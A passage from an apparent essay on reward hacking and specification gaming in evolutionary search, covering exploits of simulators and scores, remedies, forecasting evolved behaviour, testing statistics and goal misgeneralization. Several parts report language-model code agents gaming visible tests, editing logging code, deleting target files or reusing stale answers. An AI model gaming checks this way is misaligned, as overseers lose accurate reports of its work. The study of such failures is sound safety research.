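The same thing happens without a distinct exploit if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows. For example, let the chance of an error greater than $x$ fall off as $1/x^3$. The largest error among a million candidates is then typically around 100, while the best true quality is still only 4.9. The candidate with the largest error nearly always wins, and since error is independent of quality, the winner's expected quality is close to average. Selection has achieved almost nothing. (If true quality has the heavy tail and error does not, the result reverses, and the winner's score is mostly real.)

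A genetic algorithm breeds from its high scorers instead of drawing its million candidates independently, so high scorers pass on any exploit in their genomes. Under the selection scheme Koza uses, a candidate that scores twenty times the average can expect to be picked as a parent twenty times for the next generation. If its offspring inherit the exploit, they can expect to be picked about 400 times in total for the generation after that. This growth slows once there are enough of them to raise the average score.

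Lo and Zhao prove a related result for agents that generate and test variants of themselves. In their model, an agent's behaviour is the probability $f$ of choosing one of two actions, and a population grows fastest when $f$ equals the probability $p$ that this action succeeds. If the evaluation has the wrong target, the agents approach that target instead, and testing more variants gets them there sooner. The loss never goes away. Suppose that $p$ is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards behaviour suited to 0.8. By their formula, the expected loss in log growth per generation is

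$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105$$

or about 10% less growth every generation, while the measured performance keeps improving.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied thousands of runs in which language-model agents repeatedly improved code against tests they could see. The researchers also scored the code on tests hidden from the agents. On kernel tasks, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score without any gain on the hidden tests, as did 46.8% on a set of algorithm-design tasks. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% to 57.8% between 10 and 100 steps of optimisation. We would expect this from the calculation, but the study counts every gain that fails to carry over as reward hacking, and some of these must be ordinary overfitting to the visible tests, with no trick involved.

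### Patching the score and fencing off the test

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes how people usually deal with reward hacking by patching the score. They run the search, see an absurd result, change the score and run the search again. This takes time and computing, and the patch may open another loophole.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as well on their jumps. When he watched them, he saw long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and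 the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different law of physics, and they gave up on the collaboration.

A designer can also keep candidates away from the test. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which agents may edit only the kernel, while the tests, data and reference code stay fixed. This would have stopped agent 114, whose parent edited the logging code. It would not have stopped the program that deleted the target files or the kernels that picked up old answers from memory, because they did so while running. A designer therefore has to restrict what candidates can reach when they run, as well as what they can edit. But in a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose purpose is to let agents rewrite themselves, the search cannot improve any part that the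 designer puts off limits.

Another option is to limit how much a candidate can gain. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which trains a language model by reinforcement learning, replaced the raw speedup with a score of −1, 1, 2 or 3 based on correctness and speed, and reports better results. Under this cap, a bogus hundredfold speedup scores no higher than a genuine one that reaches the top grade, which cuts off the heavy tail in the calculation. But exploits can still tie for first place, and candidates have no pressure to improve beyond the top grade.

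### Varying the simulation

Many exploits depend on an accidental feature of the simulation. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using larger time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the large time steps, their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a force that sent the robots vibrating across the ground.

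In 1997 Nick Jakobi proposed a general remedy for people who evolve robot controllers in simulation. The designer decides which features of the simulation correspond to something real and which are artefacts, and varies the artefacts at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on an artefact does well in some trials and badly in others, so only controllers that don't depend on the artefacts score well consistently. Randomising the time step, for instance, would have made the vibrating robots' trick unreliable. The designer also varies the realistic features a little, because no simulation reproduces them exactly.

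Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks did very well with hardly any connections and without using most of their senses. Food and poison had always been presented alternately, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. They fixed this with a simple change to the environment, presenting the objects in random order.

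Variation also reduces the effect of luck on the score. Suppose the error in the forager's score comes entirely from which 20 maps were used, and is as large as the differences in true quality. Using 200 maps instead would cut the variance of the error to a tenth. About 91% of the winner's score would then reflect its true quality, and its expected quality would rise from 3.4 to 4.6. This would take ten times as much computing, so a thousand generations on a thousand processors would take about 28 hours instead of just under three.

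More maps would not fix a fault that is the same on every map, such as a score that ignores thorns. The designer must also think of the right things to vary. Lange and colleagues evolved kernels for speed on one input size and then tried them on others. Two of the simpler kernels lost speed, while a more complex one kept its advantage. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit depended on the temperature of his laboratory, which few designers would have thought to vary. An agent that copes with every variation may also do worse in the real conditions than one that evolved for exactly those conditions. If the variation is too wide, the search may find nothing that works.

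### Adding evaluators

If one evaluator makes mistakes, the designer can add another that makes different ones. In the calculation with normal errors, averaging two equally accurate and independent scores halves the variance of the error. Two thirds of the winning score then reflects true quality, instead of half. The expected quality of the top scorer among a million rises from 3.4 to about 4.0, but the designer has to run twice as many evaluations.

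When exploits are rare, taking the lower of two evaluators' scores works better than averaging them. An exploit that adds 20 to one score still adds 10 to the average, which is enough to win. With the lower score, a candidate has to fool both evaluators. If one candidate in 100,000 fools each evaluator, and the failures are independent, only one in ten billion fools both. Two tests that read from the same stale memory aren't independent, because a candidate that exploits the stale memory fools both.

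Lange and colleagues used language models as extra evaluators to judge whether a kernel would compile, use memory properly and give accurate numbers. The models were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time respectively, on sets of 30 kernels split evenly between good and bad, where guessing would give 50%. This was accurate enough for their main purpose of saving time on the graphics processors. Among the kernels they tested for running a network forwards, the valid share rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. Producing an optimised kernel took about $5 in model fees and under two hours on four processors. But an evaluator that misjudges about a quarter of kernels can't be the only safeguard against exploits in a large search.

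Asking the agent to check itself takes fewer resources, but the results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested a form of self-criticism, triggered either at random or when the visible score jumped. It reduced hacking on kernel tasks by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on algorithm design, and in some settings hacking increased.

A person can notice faults that no score covers, and breeders have long selected by eye. But people tire, and judging a million candidates at one second each would take nearly twelve days without a break. Lehman discusses ways to apply human judgement to more candidates, such as sharing the work among many people or training a model to predict their choices. He also points out that agents can exploit hurried judgement. If people rate a cleaning robot after a glance at the room, robots that hide the mess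 under the rug will get good ratings.

### Tasks with exact answers

In some tasks, such as finding a method of multiplying matrices, which AlphaEvolve did, a computer can check the answer completely, so selection cannot favor wrong answers that are scored as correct. A complete check can also help when a result looks suspicious. Babak Hodjat had set a system to evolve rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one of several input signals, and it produced a solution with what seemed too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected that it exploited a bug in the scoring, but when they tested it on every possible input, it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it made use of the order in which the software evaluated them.

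An exact check can still check the wrong thing. In another GenProg experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether its output was in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as being in order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Those two conditions fully specify sorting and are easy to write down, but nobody has such a list for "clean the office".

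The main drawback of this remedy is therefore what the designer has to leave out. It suits mathematics and some programming far better than agents that deal with people or an untidy physical world. A correct answer to a badly chosen task may also be worthless, as the softmax kernel shows.

### Problems that simulations leave out

Reward hacking in a simulation usually does nothing worse than waste time. Lehman is concerned with evolved agents that act in the real world. He takes five research problems that Amodei and colleagues set out for AI in general in 2016 and applies them to these agents, using an evolved robot that cleans offices as his example.

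Reward hacking is one of the problems. If the score counts messes cleaned, the robot may make messes in order to clean them. A robot can also do exactly what the designer wanted but cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase on the way. The thorns in the forager's world are an example. To penalise every kind of damage, designers would have to think of every kind first. Lehman also asks how to combine scores that are easy to obtain with occasional ones that take more effort, such as a proper test of the carpet before and after cleaning.

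Another problem is that the search itself can be unsafe. Even with a perfect score that penalises broken vases, some candidate has to break a vase before the penalty has any effect, and a mutated copy of a safe controller may not be safe. Lehman thinks this problem may be impossible to solve without some human oversight. The last problem is how an agent behaves in situations unlike those it evolved in.

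He observes that researchers in evolutionary computation mostly avoid these problems by how they design their experiments. A typical simulated robot drives around an enclosure that has walls and a target but nothing to break. This makes the experiments manageable, but a robot's good record there is little evidence about the side effects it would have elsewhere. Adding vases to the simulation takes effort and computing time, and the designer still has to guess which objects matter.

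### Easy fixes and welcome surprises

A sceptic could say that this makes too much of a few funny stories, and that is largely right for a designer who works in simulation and has time to inspect the results and run the experiment again. Most of the exploits were easy to fix once somebody had seen them. Sims's creatures went on to walk and swim properly, GenProg produced working repairs after changes to its scores or to the limits on what programs could do, and exploits often revealed bugs that the researchers were glad to know about. Lehman and colleagues make the same point, and add that experienced researchers get better at anticipating what a score will produce.

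It depends on somebody noticing the exploit, though. The researchers in these stories noticed because the result was absurd or too good to be true. Robert Feldt, who evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Enormous forces were overflowing the simulator's arithmetic, which recorded them as zero. An exploit that made a kernel look 10% faster would not have raised such suspicion. Collections of anecdotes leave out exploits that nobody noticed, so they probably make exploits look easier to catch than they are. Sakana's engineers knew about the danger and had already caught one exploit, but they still published results that depended on others.

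Designers also sometimes want to be surprised. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a range of gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage. They described each gait by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait for every combination of shares. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found a solution in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici expected their robots to steer smoothly towards a light, as in a well-known textbook design. Many of the evolved robots instead reached it by spinning, which worked better at high speed and on imperfect hardware.

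The score does not distinguish these results from the falling creatures. A robot that walks on its elbows succeeds if it only has to get home, but it would fail if it had a camera on its back. To judge whether it succeeded, someone has to look at the behaviour and know what the robot is for.

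## Forecasting the result before relying on it

Most of the designers in these stories learned what their score rewarded by watching the result. They could have worked out some of it beforehand. How much they could have worked out depends on the extent to which the environment and the score determine the agent, which is easy to count for the forager.

### Different tables with the same score

A designer can predict some rows of the winning table without running anything. For example, when all ten sensors are off, the forager should step forward. It has no memory, so if it stays put or turns whenever it sees nothing, it will stand still or spin forever in the first large empty area it reaches. A long search will almost certainly eliminate tables that do this.

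Most rows are not like this. Suppose that on all 20 maps together, the winner meets only 200 of the 1,024 sensor patterns. That is plausible, since many patterns need food and thorns crowded into several neighbouring cells at once. Now take any other table with the same actions in those 200 rows. It starts in the same places and sees the same patterns, so it takes the same first step, which brings it to the same second pattern, and so on for 500 steps. It follows the winner's path exactly and gets the same score, whatever its other 824 rows contain. The number of such tables is

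$$4^{824} \approx 10^{496}$$

The search cannot distinguish between tables with the same score, but those tables can behave differently on a new map. Even if adding maps raised the number of patterns the winner met from 200 to 600, about $10^{255}$ tables would still have its score.

The designer can still estimate how often the unscored rows will send the forager into thorns. Suppose 100 of the 200 scored patterns have thorns ahead. The thorns-ahead sensor is on in 512 patterns, so 412 of those are unscored. If the winner's ancestors never met those patterns either, chance alone filled their rows, and each of the four actions is equally likely. On average, 103 of the 412 rows will contain "step forward". The chance that none of them does is $0.75^{412}$, or about 3 in $10^{52}$. The designer can therefore be sure that this forager will walk into thorns in some of the 412 unscored patterns,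 and can expect it in about a quarter of them, but can't tell which ones without reading the table.

### How a neural network fills the gaps

A neural network uses the same weights for every pattern instead of a separate row for each. A very small one could run the forager by adding up, for each action, a constant and that action's weight for every sensor that is on. It takes the action with the highest total. With ten sensors and four actions, it has 40 weights and 4 constants, and these 44 numbers determine what it does in all 1,024 patterns.

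The patterns that affected the score therefore also influence what the network does in those that didn't. If selection has made the weight from the thorns-ahead sensor to "step forward" strongly negative, the network will avoid thorns in most of the patterns it has never encountered, whereas a table would avoid them in only three quarters of those patterns.

But suppose that touching thorns didn't lower the score, and that on the 20 maps thorns grew mostly where there was food. A network could then score well with a positive weight from the thorns-ahead sensor to "step forward". On a new map it would walk into thorns with no food on them, and it would do this in most unfamiliar patterns rather than in a quarter of them. A table's mistakes are scattered at random across the unscored rows, while a network tends to get large groups of rows right or wrong together. This makes the network easier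 to forecast if the designer knows which cues it uses, and more dangerous if the designer has guessed wrong.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) cites research which found that deep networks with randomly chosen parameters strongly favour simple outputs. The research also found that gradient descent, the usual method of training networks by small corrections that reduce the error, arrives at those outputs with similar probability. An evolved network is therefore more likely to extend its behaviour from familiar situations to new ones in some simple way than to act at random, though what is simple for the network may not seem natural to the designer.

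### The bias towards simple outcomes

Johnston and colleagues were mainly interested in biology, where the same bias appears in the step from a genome to what it produces. A random forager shows how the bias can arise. The first time it meets a pattern whose table entry is "stay put", it stops permanently, because nothing around it changes and it keeps seeing the same pattern. Each new pattern has a one in four chance of causing this, so by the time a random forager has met ten different patterns, the chance that it has stopped is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. Although all $4^{1024}$ tables are equally likely in the first generation, standing still is very common and a long, winding path across the map is rare.

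The general argument comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Johnston and colleagues explain it with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey that types directly has to hit 1,000 correct keys to produce "01" repeated 500 times. If the typewriter feeds a computer that runs whatever the monkey types, a program of 21 characters is enough. With $M$ keys, the chance rises from $1/M^{1000}$ to $1/M^{21}$. A string with no pattern has no short program, so the computer doesn't make it easier to produce.

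Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this into an approximate upper limit for practical use:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen input, such as a genome, produces the outcome $x$. $\tilde K(x)$ is the approximate complexity of $x$, which they usually estimated from how well a standard method compresses a description of it. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the system but not on $x$. For the folding of RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines its shape, they estimated $a$ at 0.32 for sequences of 55 letters. If one shape has 10 more units of complexity than another, the upper limit on its probability is therefore about nine times lower ($2^{3.2} \approx 9$).

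They expect the formula to hold under five conditions:

- The rules that turn inputs into outcomes are simple compared with the outcomes.
- There are many more inputs than outcomes.
- There are many possible outcomes.
- The rules are nonlinear.
- The rules do not mostly produce outcomes that look random to a compression program but have a short recipe, such as the digits of π.

The forager's table fails the second condition if "outcome" means its complete list of responses, because each table gives a different list, but meets it if "outcome" means the path on a particular map, because enormous numbers of tables produce the same path. Whether the bias helps with a forecast can therefore depend on what the designer wants to forecast.

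Dingle and colleagues also built a system that breaks the first condition. It multiplied a string of 32 bits by a fixed grid of randomly chosen plus and minus ones, then turned each result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. The system was heavily biased, with more than half of the inputs producing fewer than 0.1% of the outcomes, but the most frequent outcomes were no simpler than the rest. The final step resembles what happens in a simple neural network, which is a reason not to assume that every system containing a network will be biased towards simple outcomes. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, from 2024, still treats which systems show simplicity bias as an open question.

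The formula describes random genomes, and selection could override it. Johnston and colleagues tested this by evolving sets of square tiles that stick together into larger shapes. All 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles got the top score, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population, though they would almost never have appeared if selection were all that mattered.

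The researchers could also predict how often evolution would produce each shape by generating 100 million random genomes and counting how often each shape appeared. A designer can do the same before a search, and it takes much less computation than the search.

This test favours the forecast because all the competing shapes had equal scores. Johnston and colleagues argue that a strong bias can also outweigh differences in score, since selection can't favour a variant that never turns up. But their populations had 100 members, and a complex variant that scores better is much more likely to turn up in a population of a million. The formula gives only an upper limit, so some simple outcomes are rare too. Complex outcomes may also be more common in total because there are so many of them.

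A designer can apply this by asking what simple behaviour would be enough to get a good score. Someone who had asked this when the score was average ground speed might have thought of falling over.

### Forecasting from the rules of a game

When agents' scores depend on one another, a designer can sometimes forecast the mix of behaviours in the population by treating the environment as a game. Suppose that two foragers often reach the same piece of food, worth $V$ points. Some foragers always fight for it and others never do. A fighter who meets a peaceful forager takes all the food, and two peaceful foragers share it. Two fighters are equally likely to win, and the loser pays a cost $C$, so they average $(V-C)/2$ each. (Biologists call this the hawk-dove game.) If a fraction $p$ of the population fights, the average payoffs are

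$$\text{fighters: } p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)V \qquad \text{peaceful: } (1-p)\frac{V}{2}$$

When $C$ is larger than $V$, fighting and not fighting score equally if a fraction $p = V/C$ of the foragers fight. If food is worth 2 points and the cost is 6, that fraction is one third. When fewer than a third fight, fighting scores higher and spreads, and when more than a third do, it declines. The designer can therefore expect a forager's opponent to fight in about a third of encounters, without knowing anything about the genomes. This assumes that the population is large and meets at random, and that the designer has thought of every strategy. The forecast could be wrong if, for example, some foragers fight only for food they reached first.

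When a game has several equilibria, the calculation doesn't show which one the agents will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. When the game repeats, a population that always defects is in equilibrium, because nobody can do better by switching strategies. If the chance of another round is always at least two thirds, a population that plays "tit for tat" is also in equilibrium. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

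The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for programs that played the repeated game, with 15 programs in the first and 62 in the second. Tit for tat won both. He then used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies, scoring them against programs from the second tournament. The evolved strategies played well and resembled tit for tat. Axelrod could not have predicted this from the list of equilibria, because the list includes permanent defection. But the opponents in his experiment stayed the same, so someone who knew them could have worked out that cooperating with most of them would score well.

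### Fifty runs of the same evolution

A designer who can't calculate the result can run the search repeatedly and see which results recur. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) with Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. People set the rewards, as they do in breeding, but code that runs faster makes more copies without anyone picking the parents.

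The researchers ran 50 populations that differed only in their random seed. Each started with 3,600 copies of one ancestor, a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Programs received extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations on pairs of 32-bit numbers, with larger rewards for harder operations. The hardest, called EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two numbers have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times as fast, while performing the easiest operation doubled its speed.

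EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In principle, 16 mutations to the ancestor could have produced it, but the successful lineages took between 51 and 721 steps, counting a step whenever an offspring differed from its parent. The first genomes to perform EQU were between 49 and 356 instructions long, and the minimum number of instructions they needed for it ranged from 17 to 43. Their parents could already perform at least four of the eight easier operations, but no single one of the eight was shared by all the parents.

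In one lineage that the researchers followed in detail, a mutation destroyed the ability to perform one of the easier operations and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had the resulting genome. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Nobody could have forecast that this population would evolve EQU through those two individuals.

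The rewards had a much more predictable effect. Lenski and colleagues tried 36 other environments, each without the reward for one or two of the easier operations. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), which is not clearly different from 23 of 50 (46%). They then ran 50 populations in which only EQU was rewarded. It never evolved, although these populations produced more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Without rewards for the easier operations, selection did not preserve the pieces from which EQU could be built.

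A designer who knew these results could forecast that a search with intermediate rewards would succeed about half the time and that one without them would probably fail. They could say very little about the code that would evolve, and they would have trouble forecasting what else the winner could do, because 20 of the 23 mutations that completed EQU broke at least one operation that the parent could perform.

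### Adaptation, chance and history

When several winners share a trait, the environment may have favoured it, or they may all have inherited it from the same ancestor. The standard way to tell these apart is to take several populations with different pasts, make several copies of each, and let all the copies evolve in the same new environment. A change that all the copies share is probably adaptation. Differences between copies of the same population must come from chance, and lasting differences between the groups of copies come from history.

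Travisano and colleagues used this design on bacteria in 1995. Adaptation to a new sugar largely erased the effects of history on fitness, while chance and history mattered more for cell size, which was less closely tied to fitness. Wagenaar and Adami ran a similar study with digital organisms in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004). Adaptation mattered most when the new environment was very different from the old one. When the two were similar, adaptation was slower and history mattered more.

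This matters most when designers save time by starting a search from an earlier winner, usually for a similar task, because history then has the most influence. Ten searches that start from the same old winner may agree on a trait only because they inherited it, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the new score rewards. Similarly, if a language model proposes the changes, and every run uses the same model and starting program, the winners may resemble each other because the model tends to propose similar changes.

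Bacteria provide the longest record of repeated evolution. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould suggested that history would make life turn out differently if it could be replayed, while the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thought the result would be more or less the same, as National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* recounts. In 1988 Lenski began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), growing 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in the same conditions. According to the LTEE's website, fitness has followed very similar but not identical paths in the different populations.

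But one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the growth medium all along. Blount and colleagues reported this in 2008. The laboratory had frozen samples of the population as it evolved, so they could test whether the change was a lucky accident that might have happened at any time. They thawed bacteria from different periods and let them evolve again. The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* reports that bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never gained the ability, while some from later generations did. Earlier mutations had apparently made this change more likely. A forecaster who had seen only the other 11 populations would have had little reason to expect it.

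Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed experiments of this kind and found that results often repeat when defined broadly, for example as changes to the same gene rather than the same mutation. Selection is less likely to produce the same result in lineages that have diverged further. The evidence can therefore support either Gould or Conway Morris, depending on how narrowly results are defined and how far the lineages have diverged.

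### Using many seeds to make a forecast

These experiments suggest a procedure for the forager's designer:

1. Write down the traits that matter and how to measure them, before looking at any winner. Any group of winners will have something in common, and it is easy to be impressed by it afterwards.
2. Run the search with 20 different seeds. Each run should have a new random starting population and its own randomly generated maps.
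3. Put all 20 winners through the same situations and record which of them show each trait.
4. Do the same with some random tables, to see how often the trait occurs without selection.
5. Rely on a trait in a future winner only if nearly all the runs produced it and random tables seldom do.

At just under three hours per search, the 20 runs would take a little over two days. All the winners should step forward when they see nothing. If there is food on the left and the right but none ahead, about half the winners should turn left and half right, since neither direction is better. The designer can then forecast that the next winner will turn towards food, but not whether it will turn left or right.

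In a row that never affected a score, five winners will all have the same action by luck with probability $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256, so they will agree on about three of 824 such rows. With ten winners the probability is 1 in 262,144, and they will probably agree on none. If ten winners do agree on a row, something other than luck almost certainly caused it.

Estimating a percentage precisely takes more runs. In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, 23 of 50 runs succeeded, a rate of 46%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 32% to 60%. Even a trait that appeared in all 20 runs may be missing from an occasional later one, and the designer needs a statistical bound on the failure rate to know how often that could happen.

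A behavior that recurs in every run may still be an exploit, since the runs may all use the same faulty simulator. The designer can still learn from this that the environment or the score is at fault and that another seed will not help. Giving each run its own maps keeps runs from agreeing just because they share maps, but they may still agree because of a mistake in how the designer generates maps.

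Forecasting also conflicts with getting the best agent. A designer with winners from 20 runs will want to keep the one with the highest score. If it scores far above the others, it probably does something they don't, and the other 19 runs provide no evidence about whether that is a clever method or an exploit. The designer then has to either choose a more typical winner with a lower score or examine the unusual behaviour directly.

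### When the opponents evolve too

Axelrod's strategies faced the same programs throughout. In coevolution, the opponents also evolve, so an agent's score depends on which opponents exist at the time. People use coevolution because it can make the challenges harder as the agents improve, and because some tasks, such as playing a game, have no obvious absolute score.

Competitive co-evolution often cycles through the same strategies instead of producing lasting progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain how this can happen with predators and prey. Suppose the predators use strategy A, which catches prey using B. The prey switch to C, which escapes A, and the predators respond with D, which catches C. But B escapes D, so the prey return to B, and the predators then return to A. Each change is an improvement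 against the current opponents, but after four changes both sides are back to their original strategies. Simione and Nolfi describe such cycles as the most common outcome of earlier experiments.

A designer who knew about the cycle could forecast that the final predator would use A or D. Which one it used would depend on the generation in which the search stopped and on the seed, which could shift the cycle. Real searches are less regular. When pairs of simulated species evolved to compete for control of a cube, the lead changed many times in some runs, and in others one species led throughout.

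A designer can learn little from the scores about whether agents are improving. If predators and prey improve at the same rate, their scores stay level, just as they do if neither improves. A predator's score can also rise because the prey have got worse. Researchers therefore match saved agents against opponents from earlier and later generations. Testing every pairing can also take too many contests. If each of a million foragers competed once against every other, a generation would need about 500 billion. The search has to use a sample of opponents instead, so every score depends partly on which opponents are drawn.

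Keeping an archive of old champions and making new agents compete against all of them prevents the agents from forgetting how to beat old opponents, but Simione and Nolfi point out that it can also fit them too closely to the archive. In an earlier experiment with predator and prey robots, agents evolved this way got better against the archive but were less effective overall than agents from a plain search. Randomly generated opponents avoid this overfitting, but they never get stronger.

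Simione and Nolfi's own method holds back some opponents for testing. From two populations of 80, it picks 10 agents and 10 varied opponents and evolves the agents against them for a number of generations. It then tests the 10 evolved agents and the original 80 against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80. An agent that has improved against the 10 by getting worse against the other 70 tends to drop out. They report that this led to progress over many generations against opponents in general, including ones the agents had not met. That makes it easier to forecast that a predator will catch prey well. The prey in their experiments were robots of the same design, though, so a designer who wants the predator to catch anything else has to test it on the new prey.

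## Testing the agent that wins

When the search ends, the designer can run the winning agent in new situations and count how often it fails. Suppose the forager fails if it collects fewer than ten pieces of food in a walk of 500 steps, and the designer runs the winner on 3,000 maps without a failure. What this proves depends on how the designer chose the winner and where the maps came from.

### What a clean record proves

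Let $e$ be the agent's failure rate, meaning the share of walks in actual use that fail. If the tests are independent and come from the situations of actual use, the agent passes all $n$ of them with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all of 3,000 tests with probability $0.999^{3000}$, or just under 5%. A worse agent would pass them all even less often. If an agent does pass all 3,000, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. More generally, if it passes all of $n$ tests, they say the rate is below about $3/n$. If the agent fails once, the designer needs about 4,740 tests for the same conclusion.

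The probability that this particular agent is good depends on how common good agents are, so it is not simply the 95%. Suppose only one agent in a hundred never fails, and the other 99 each fail 0.1% of the time. On average, about five of those 99 will pass all 3,000 tests, along with the one that never fails, so most agents with a clean record will sometimes fail. A designer who has reason to think good agents are rare should require more tests.

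The calculation also assumes that the designer chose the agent before seeing how it did on these tests. Suppose they ran a million candidates on the same 3,000 maps and kept one with a perfect record. Even if every candidate had a failure rate of 0.4%, four times the limit, each would have about a 6 in a million chance of passing on every map. About six would pass by luck, and the designer would pick one of them.

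To correct for this, the designer can add up the chances. If there are $N$ candidates with failure rates of at least $e$, the probability that one or more of them pass all the tests is at most

$$N(1-e)^n$$

This holds even if the candidates are close relatives that tend to fail on the same maps. Setting it to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln (N/0.05)}{-\ln(1-e)}$$

which is about 16,800 tests for a million candidates and a failure rate of 0.1%. The requirement grows slowly with the size of the search. A billion candidates would need about 23,700 tests.

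However, counting the candidates is enough only if they exist before the designer draws the tests, as they do when the last generation faces new maps. If every generation faces the same maps, later generations are bred from parents that did well on those maps. In that case, the designer can safely count every table the search could have produced. There are $4^{1024}$ such tables, so the formula requires about 1.42 million tests.

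A designer can use much less computation by setting aside 3,000 maps that play no part in the search and running only the winner on them. Those maps did not influence the choice of winner, so $N$ is 1 and 3,000 tests are enough again. At a million steps per second, one processor can run these tests in 1.5 seconds.

Tests stay fresh only until the designer acts on the results. If the winner fails and the designer tries the runner-up on the same maps, the designer is now using those maps to select an agent. Using new maps for each attempt avoids this, but each attempt is still another chance for a flawed agent to pass by luck. If a designer tries ten agents that each have a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes all 3,000 of its fresh tests.

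### Ten failures a day

If people use an agent 10,000 times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year. That may be fine for a forager that returns without food when it fails, but not for a machine that injures someone each time.

The designer would need about 11 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that such an agent fails less than once a year on average. The forager could do these in an hour and a half on one processor. An office robot that needs ten minutes for each test would take three weeks to do 3,000 tests and about 200 years to do 11 million. A thousand robots could finish in about 11 weeks, but the designer would still need 11 million realistic offices to test them in.

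The tests must also be independent, and they are easy to overcount. The forager takes 10,000 steps across its 20 maps, but these are not 10,000 independent tests, because an agent that starts going round in circles at step 100 of a map repeats the same mistake for the remaining 400 steps. Likewise, 3,000 conversations that a language model wrote from the same ten outlines may contain little more information than ten conversations.

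Drawing tests from actual use is harder, because the agent is usually not yet in use. A company with an earlier version of the product can come close to doing so. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses recent real conversations to predict, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. Outside evaluators, who have less of a stake in a favourable result, usually can't do the same because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private and laboratories generally can't share them. Even the company's sample comes from use of the previous model, and people may ask different things of a better one.

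### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can pass any number of tests and still fail regularly in actual use if all the tests share a feature that actual use lacks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network according to the rewards the agent receives, rather than by evolution. But the problem they found depends on what the tests could distinguish, so an evolved agent could have it too.

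CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

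The reward was correct, and the game had no bug for the agent to exploit. In the training levels, going for the coin and going right earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

A designer could have tested such an agent on 3,000 new levels of the original kind and found almost nothing wrong. The bound would have been valid for levels with the coin at the end, but it would not have applied to levels with the coin elsewhere.

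Later experiments tested whether agents sought out the coin or only ran into it by accident on their way across the level. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a standard agent with a baseline for accidental hits. The standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference might come from the standard agent being better at staying alive, since it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

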